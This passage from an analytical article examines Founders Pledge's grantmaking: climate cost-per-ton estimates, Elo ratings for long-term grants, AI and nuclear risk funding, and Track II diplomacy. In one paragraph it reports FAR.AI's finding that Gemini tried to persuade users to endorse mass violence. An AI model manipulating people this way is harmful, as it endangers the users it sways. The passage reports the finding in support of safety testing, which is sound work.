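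Grilo also objected to the emphasis on the 91%, arguing that a risk-neutral funder should choose the option with the higher expected value, even if it loses in most simulations. Ackva replied that the average ratio between the two options is what matters in general. But that isn't the same as comparing their expected values, and it can mislead badly. If two charities are each equally likely to score 1 or 10, independently of each other, the average ratio makes each look three times as good as the other. Grilo was right on this point, although B wins on either measure.

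### A dollar a ton

The multiplier method is weaker when Founders Pledge uses it to produce an absolute number. Grilo's comparison of climate with malaria assumed that one dollar to the climate fund averts 3.41 tons of carbon dioxide, a cost of about 29 cents a ton. Matthew Dahlhausen, a critic of nuclear advocacy, replied that this figure wasn't credible because it came from an old calculation that assumed advocacy would make reactors cheap enough to replace coal.

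Ackva agreed that nobody should rely on the old calculation, but he defended a range of 10 cents to $10 a ton by different reasoning. He argued that direct action can cut emissions for $100 a ton, and that advocacy cuts ten times as much per dollar, which brings the cost to $10. Another factor of ten, from better technology or from drawing in other donors, brings it to $1, before discounts for failure and for work that others would have funded. Ackva cited political science research for the first factor of ten. He offered only plausible mechanisms for the second, and the estimated cost would be ten times higher without it. At $1 a ton, Grilo's own calculation puts the climate fund roughly level with GiveWell's charities instead of three times better.

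Dahlhausen returned to the subject in a 2026 forum post that also criticized Giving Green, another group that recommends climate charities. Dahlhausen called nuclear advocacy a mistake and counted 17% of Founders Pledge's climate grants as specifically nuclear, or 46% including related work. Ackva answered that by the same generous counting, 49% of the grants also supported geothermal energy, since most of them support several technologies. His main argument was that money is misallocated. Experts disagree widely about how much nuclear power the world needs, he wrote, but climate foundations ignore the optimists because the environmental movement developed in opposition to nuclear power. Founders Pledge has funded "clean firm power", meaning low-carbon electricity that doesn't depend on the weather, since 2018. Its *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should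 (at least)* makes a similar case.

Dahlhausen asked how advocacy would solve nuclear power's main problem, cost. Ackva pointed to a US law that streamlines licensing and to a pledge by more than 20 countries to triple nuclear capacity. Dahlhausen replied that neither had done much about cost, and asked Founders Pledge to stop claiming $1 a ton or less without a calculation that others could check. Lerner then wrote that Dahlhausen hadn't addressed the central disagreement, and that he had asked Ackva not to engage further, to save the team's time.

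Ackva explains well why nuclear power is neglected, but his evidence that more money would work is a set of political changes, and he says advocates only partly caused them. The request for a checkable figure was reasonable, and Lerner did not give one in his reply.

### From Petrov points to chess ratings

Grants meant to protect the long-term future are even harder to measure, because success means a catastrophe doesn't happen. Founders Pledge used to rate them in Petrov points, named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer widely credited with preventing a nuclear war in 1983. One Petrov point was an improvement of one hundred-millionth of a percent in the value of the whole future for every million dollars spent. A grant could earn points by making an existential catastrophe less likely this century, or by making the future better if none occurred.

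A $1 million grant scores about 10,000 Petrov points if it cuts by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy almost everything of value in the future. If the reduction is only one in a billion, the grant scores 10. Researchers had almost no evidence for choosing between such numbers, and they met in large groups to agree on them. Founders Pledge dropped Petrov points because the process was slow and subjective, the results were hard to explain to donors, and every update required another meeting, according to its unsigned account from 2024 or later, *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities*.

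The team first tried to calculate ratings from numerical impact multipliers, but found this too complex to be dependable. In 2023, researcher Tom Barnes proposed borrowing the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results against each other. Researchers would only have to decide which of two grants is better, not how much good each one does, and would use impact multipliers to explain the choice.

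Every new grant starts with a rating of 1000. Before each comparison, the standard chess formula gives an expected score, where d is the grant's rating minus its opponent's:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It changes the rating by at most 32 points:

New rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected score)

Founders Pledge then converts each rating, R, to a scale on which every 200 points means ten times the impact:

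Published rating = 100 × 10^((R − 1000)/200)

The published example compares BioPSA, an imaginary nonprofit that briefs the US government on catastrophic biological risks, with VaccDev, an imaginary lab that develops vaccines. Both prepare for extreme threats. BioPSA wins because its work isn't tied to particular pathogens and it can influence government spending.

BioPSA is new, so it starts at 1000, or 100 on the published scale. VaccDev starts at 603 on the published scale, which corresponds to a rating of about 1156. BioPSA's expected score is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^(156/400)), or about 0.29. Beating VaccDev adds 32 × (1 − 0.29), or about 23 points, to BioPSA's rating, which raises its published rating from 100 to 130. VaccDev's published rating falls to 462. After two more wins and a loss, BioPSA reaches 160.

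### What a tenfold difference means

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated grant | Odds of winning | Published difference in impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Even | None |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 3.2 times |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 10 times |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 100 times |

A grant with a 200-point lead should win about three comparisons in four. Founders Pledge treats that lead as ten times the impact, but nothing in the comparisons supports that figure. The conversion squares the odds of winning. If the team had used the odds without squaring them, the same lead would mean 3.2 times the impact, and a grant that now scores 10,000 would score 1,000. The tenfold figure is a convention the team chose because it expects large differences between grants, so it isn't evidence that such differences exist.

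More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because a win shows only which grant the researchers preferred. A grant that is clearly 10% better than its rival wins every time, and so does one that is ten times better. The team is considering recording probabilities, such as a 90% chance that one grant is better, but those would measure the researchers' confidence, not the size of the difference. In the climate demonstration, the geothermal group won 91% of the simulations and did 33 times as much good on average. On the Elo scale, a 91% expected score would mean it was 100 times as good.

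A grant needs only one comparison to get a rating. Founders Pledge considers this an advantage when researchers are short of time, though it says accurate ratings need several comparisons and hasn't settled on a minimum. One comparison can't move a new grant below 69 or above 145 on the published scale, and a grant needs at least seven wins to reach 1,000. A new grant's rating therefore mostly reflects the starting value that every grant receives.

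In the published example, the researchers have just decided that BioPSA is better than VaccDev, but the ratings still make VaccDev 3.6 times as good. BioPSA would have to win four times in a row to overtake it. Changing ratings slowly makes sense in chess, where the weaker player sometimes wins and another game provides new evidence. But if the same researchers compare the same two grants again using the same multipliers, they will probably just repeat their first opinion.

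People can often say which of two grants is better when they couldn't put a number on either, and Founders Pledge requires its researchers to defend each choice. With enough comparisons by people who reason independently, the system is a better way to rank grants than debating estimates in hundred-millionths of a percent. But the ratings can't help a member decide between a biosecurity group and malaria nets, because every rating would stay the same if all long-term grants did a tenth as much good as the team believes.

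## AI and other catastrophic risks in the portfolio, 2022 to 2026

Founders Pledge makes long-term grants through a program on global catastrophic risks, which are events that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. It opened a managed fund for this work in 2022. The launch announcement listed five risks: war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, pandemics and emerging technologies. Founders Pledge emphasized relations between great powers because it thought they affected several of the biggest dangers at once. The AI category included autonomous weapons and systems powerful enough to transform society. Founders Pledge argued that some of this work would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test just by protecting people alive today, so donors didn't have to care about the distant future to support it.

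This fund spends its money fairly soon, while the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which Founders Pledge also set up, invests donations until they can do the most good, possibly decades from now. If its investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, they double in about 14 years. Waiting that long does more good if the best grants then do more than half as much good per dollar as the best grants now. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years have a strong reason to prefer the fund that spends sooner.

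### The 2024 AI guide

In 2024 Founders Pledge released a 140-page report on AI by Tom Barnes, a researcher who had spent part of that year working on AI policy in the UK government. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* summarizes the report's argument that highly capable general AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades and may arrive within a few years, that companies are racing to build it without enough caution, and that governments are too poorly equipped to restrain them. Barnes set four priorities for donors: making the world more resilient, improving governments' capacity, coordinating the major players and advancing technical safety research. To cover them, Founders Pledge recommended FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project, the Institute for Law and AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

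When Founders Pledge posted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter disputed the claim about racing. The commenter argued that developers would suffer from an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, so a fully informed company might have no reason to be reckless. In the commenter's view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do, rather than greed. The argument about shared harm is hasty, because a company's leaders can risk eight billion lives while considering only their own, and they keep much of the profit if things go well. They may also believe that a less careful rival will go ahead anyway.

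The distinction still matters for grants because bad incentives require regulation, while ignorance requires research into what AI systems can do and how they will affect the world. The commenter also rejected the idea that humanity gets only one try at making AI safe, since developers can learn from many weaker systems first. The chance to learn from those systems is another reason to fund testing.

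### A precondition, or one risk factor among several

In *Cause Area Lead* (2025), a job advertisement for someone to run the program, Founders Pledge called relations between great powers a major risk factor for AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. It gave the example of US-China competition leading one side to deploy unsafe AI. On its 2026 page for the program, which Lerner now leads, Founders Pledge goes further and calls great-power cooperation "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology".

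The reasoning is that one country's precautions may not be enough. If the United States screens orders for synthetic DNA, a terrorist can order from a country that doesn't. Precautions can even backfire if a rival mistakes a stockpile of medical countermeasures for preparation to use a biological weapon.

These arguments support "risk factor" better than "precondition". A test that leads an American company to fix a dangerous model makes people safer even if the US and Chinese governments aren't talking. The program's grants suggest that its staff believe this too.

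In 2025 the fund made ten grants worth $1.68 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2025). Seven of them, worth about $990,000, dealt with AI, and four of these supported international dialogues. One gave $200,000 for talks between US and Chinese experts on advanced AI and its overlap with biosecurity. Another gave $250,000 for talks among the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, since the three Asian partners control much of the world's chipmaking. The other three AI grants paid for journalism, expertise in the US government and training for arms control negotiators. The largest grant of the year, $400,000, went to research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started.

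*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by Founders Pledge senior researcher Sammy Martin, describes AI grants that look quite different.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI systems manipulate people |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 AI policy and biosecurity organizations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU's AI regulator |
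| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard that makes test results comparable |

None of the five pays for talks between rival powers. Donors in the Founders Pledge community gave $200,000 of the total directly. The fund paid the rest, about $965,000, which is nearly as much as it spent on AI in all of 2025.

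The FAR.AI grant has the clearest record behind it. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when someone directly asked it to. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google reduced Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The new grant pays for tests that the EU AI Office can use to enforce its rules, a power it gained in August 2026. A regulator with legal powers but no tests gives donors a fairly convincing reason to fund this work, and that reason has little to do with great-power cooperation.

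### Does little funding mean high impact?

Founders Pledge argues that philanthropists neglect unofficial diplomacy, often called Track II, in which scientists, retired officials and other experts from rival countries meet privately. The participants have no authority to negotiate, but many brief their governments afterward. Founders Pledge estimates that programs involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy, and ranks them among the highest-leverage opportunities in the field.

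Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report that Lerner gave feedback on, explains how such meetings might help. Each side may learn that the other is less hostile than it feared, and experts can work through technical problems that busy diplomats neglect. During the Cold War, participants in the Pugwash conferences proposed sealed seismic detectors to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes. The idea helped move deadlocked talks toward the Limited Test Ban Treaty, though the treaty didn't use it.

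In a more recent example, from 2020, parts of China's military apparently believed that a US attack in the South China Sea was imminent. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials raised the fear through unofficial dialogues, that it reached the Pentagon, and that American leaders then called their counterparts to deny that an attack was coming. If this is right, a few meetings may have helped defuse a confrontation between nuclear powers. But the account of the dialogues' role comes from a single unnamed source.

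The statistical evidence for unofficial, or Track II, talks is thin. Tobias Böhmelt, who studies conflict mediation, found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. But governments may permit unofficial talks mainly when they are already willing to make a deal, and Founders Pledge treats the result as weak evidence. It also warns that participants can spread disinformation or get in the way of official negotiators, and it says its report isn't a definitive case that Track II works.

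Suppose a session costs $200,000, the middle of the range Founders Pledge gives. At $5,000 per life, the figure Lerner has used for GiveWell's top charities, the same money would save 40 lives. To match that, the session must reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one in 2.5 million. If the true reduction is one in 250 million, the session does only a hundredth as much good as giving the money to those charities. Nobody has evidence that could show which of the two reductions is closer to the truth.

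This calculation doesn't use the $1 million to $4 million figure. A small budget makes it more likely that good projects still need funding, but it isn't evidence of whether those projects work. The figure also leaves out spending by governments, some of which fund these dialogues.

The estimate is rough even as a measure of philanthropy. Founders Pledge, by its own account, gave about $680,000 in 2025 to dialogues involving the United States and its rivals, which would be 17% to 68% of the field's funding. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records another $300,000 that year for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. If those dialogues count as part of the field, the two funders' grants alone nearly reach the estimate's lower bound of about $1 million.

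Money may not be what the field lacks. On 3 December 2025 the fund held $7.46 million, enough to pay for every US-linked dialogue at the estimated rate for roughly two to seven years. Much of that money had arrived late in the year, it has to cover other risks too, and Founders Pledge said it would spend most of it in the coming quarters. But a shortage of good projects, or of staff to find them, would explain the balance equally well.

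There is some evidence on the other side. A consortium of nuclear funders that Founders Pledge co-founded received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose 12, for a total of $5.44 million. Many people want funding, at least for nuclear work, but a donor would need to know how good the best rejected project was.

### What Lerner has said himself

People other than Lerner wrote most of what Founders Pledge has published about the program. He gives his own views mainly in forum comments.

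On 11 November 2025, Lerner called AI "critically important" but criticized the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, for covering it too much. The nonprofit had said in *Changes to the 80k podcast* (2025) that it expected around 80% of episodes to focus on AI. Lerner worried that newcomers would never start listening, because most of the people he knew outside effective altruism were sick of the subject. He thought someone might instead come for three hours on vaccines, subscribe, and learn about AI later. He offered no audience figures. His hope that listeners would move from one cause to another is also in some tension with his 2023 remark that members seldom move between worldviews, although getting someone to hear about a new cause is much easier than getting them to fund it.

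In 2023 Lerner asked whether anyone had done a formal probabilistic assessment of the risk that AI causes human extinction. He suggested using fault trees and event trees, which engineers use for nuclear plants. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forward through its possible consequences. If every branch is assigned a probability, either method can be used to estimate the overall risk.

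Researchers have since adapted these methods to AI, and by June 2026 one quantitative assessment of the risk of humans losing control of AI had combined both kinds of tree. Its probabilities came from expert judgment, so the assessment makes the assumptions easier to inspect but not much more certain. Lerner doesn't appear to have published his own estimate of AI risk or a ranking of AI against global health. A member can't decide whether to move $100,000 from bednets to AI safety based only on the description "critically important".

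He has been more specific about nuclear war. Also in 2023, another forum user claimed that the long-term future would probably be fine if 1,000 to 10,000 people survived a catastrophe. Lerner replied that the evidence was quite limited, and that losing 99.9999% of a species looks like a serious extinction risk. For humans, that would leave about 8,000 people. He argued that mistakenly ruling out a way for humanity to die out could be extremely harmful, and that very few things could kill that many people. The other user answered that about 300 people might be enough to rebuild and that hundreds of millions would probably survive a real nuclear war.

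Lerner accepted that there are strong arguments for ranking nuclear war below other extinction risks, but argued that a lower-ranked risk can still offer excellent grants at the margin. He is right, and the case for the program's nuclear work doesn't depend on how nuclear war ranks as an extinction risk, since a war that killed hundreds of millions would be terrible even if humanity survived. The funding is certainly small. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christian Ruhl, then a Founders Pledge researcher, put philanthropic spending on nuclear risk at about $32 million a year, a third of the budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. As with Track II, there may therefore be room for a good grant, but low funding doesn't prove that one exists.

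### What a forecasting grant should buy

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no tangible results. Lerner replied in 2026 that he shared some of this skepticism but thought it was too early to judge. Founders Pledge has made many forecasting grants, and Lerner is a successful forecaster himself.

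Lerner thinks making forecasts even more precise is probably not worth funding, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He thinks grants should instead help institutions reason better, by asking useful questions, exposing disagreements and revising their views as events unfold. He had investigated a large grant that started a forecasting practice at a security think tank, and almost everyone he spoke to valued the process more than the forecasts.

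This is a sensible goal, but better judgment is much harder to verify than forecasts, whose main advantage is that anyone can score them. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, responding to Abramovitch, said its research had informed some very important decisions but that many of the details were confidential.

Lerner's example also works only for mid-range probabilities. Many of the probabilities that matter for catastrophic risk are tiny, like the lobbying odds in his 2023 essay, and better calibration at that scale would be very valuable if it were achievable.

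### Where the money goes

In July 2025 Lerner shared a list of ten large grants, written by Hannah Yang, who led the research team's communications. He wanted to correct the impressions that Founders Pledge funds only climate work, that members' interests drive its choices, and that it doesn't move much money. Four grants for global development came to $24.4 million, three for climate to $12.5 million, and three for catastrophic risk to about $7.4 million. The only grant with much connection to AI was $1.86 million to start a Berkeley lab that studies military technology.

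These are selected examples from 2021 to 2025, and they mix advised grants with grants from the funds. One $8 million grant to an African education program makes up almost a fifth of the total. The causes rank differently when only the managed funds are counted. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) puts the climate fund's spending at $40 million in 2025, about 24 times what the catastrophic risk fund granted. Donors decide how much each fund receives, so neither comparison shows which cause the researchers think does more good per dollar.

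Tax data seem to show much more money going to AI. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* (2026), a summary of the US organization's filings, lists the ten largest recipients in 2024. Four of them work on AI safety and together received about $2.95 million, more than the catastrophic risk fund had granted in total before 2025.

Someone other than Founders Pledge probably chose much of this giving, though a tax return lists only the recipients, not who chose them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, publishes his grants. They include $584,000 in new money for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, and $540,000 for the Safe AI Forum. Both match Grantable's figures to the nearest thousand. His $1.096 million for the Center for AI Safety also fits a $1.1 million payment to what appears to be the same group. The amounts for a fourth recipient, Palisade Research,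 don't match. The most likely explanation is that Tallinn sent some of his gifts through Founders Pledge's payment system.

### Who has checked the fund

No outside evaluator appears to have assessed the catastrophic risk fund. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* says the organization once recommended the fund because Founders Pledge ran it, but stopped after limiting its list to evaluators it had investigated and chosen to rely on. Its 2024 investigation of Founders Pledge covered only the global health fund. Reviewers can easily spot errors like the extra zero found in that investigation, but they may never discover a mistaken guess about a war that didn't happen.

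An evaluator could start by reconciling the fund's accounts. Founders Pledge reported that $5.1 million was contributed to the fund and $2.1 million granted in 2024 alone, but its later all-time totals imply only $2.7 million and $1.9 million through the end of 2024. The figures reported for 2024 may include gifts that never passed through the fund.

Support from other funders is the closest thing to an outside check. The fund provided seed money for Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes, and Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $2.32 million grant to the same group. This is weaker evidence than GiveWell's later support for global health grantees, because GiveWell can use trials and death rates, while funders of catastrophic risk work mostly rely on each other's judgment. The people making those judgments at Founders Pledge have also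 changed. Ruhl, who wrote much of its nuclear research, ran the fund until partway through 2026, and the program's page now lists Lerner, Martin and a research assistant.
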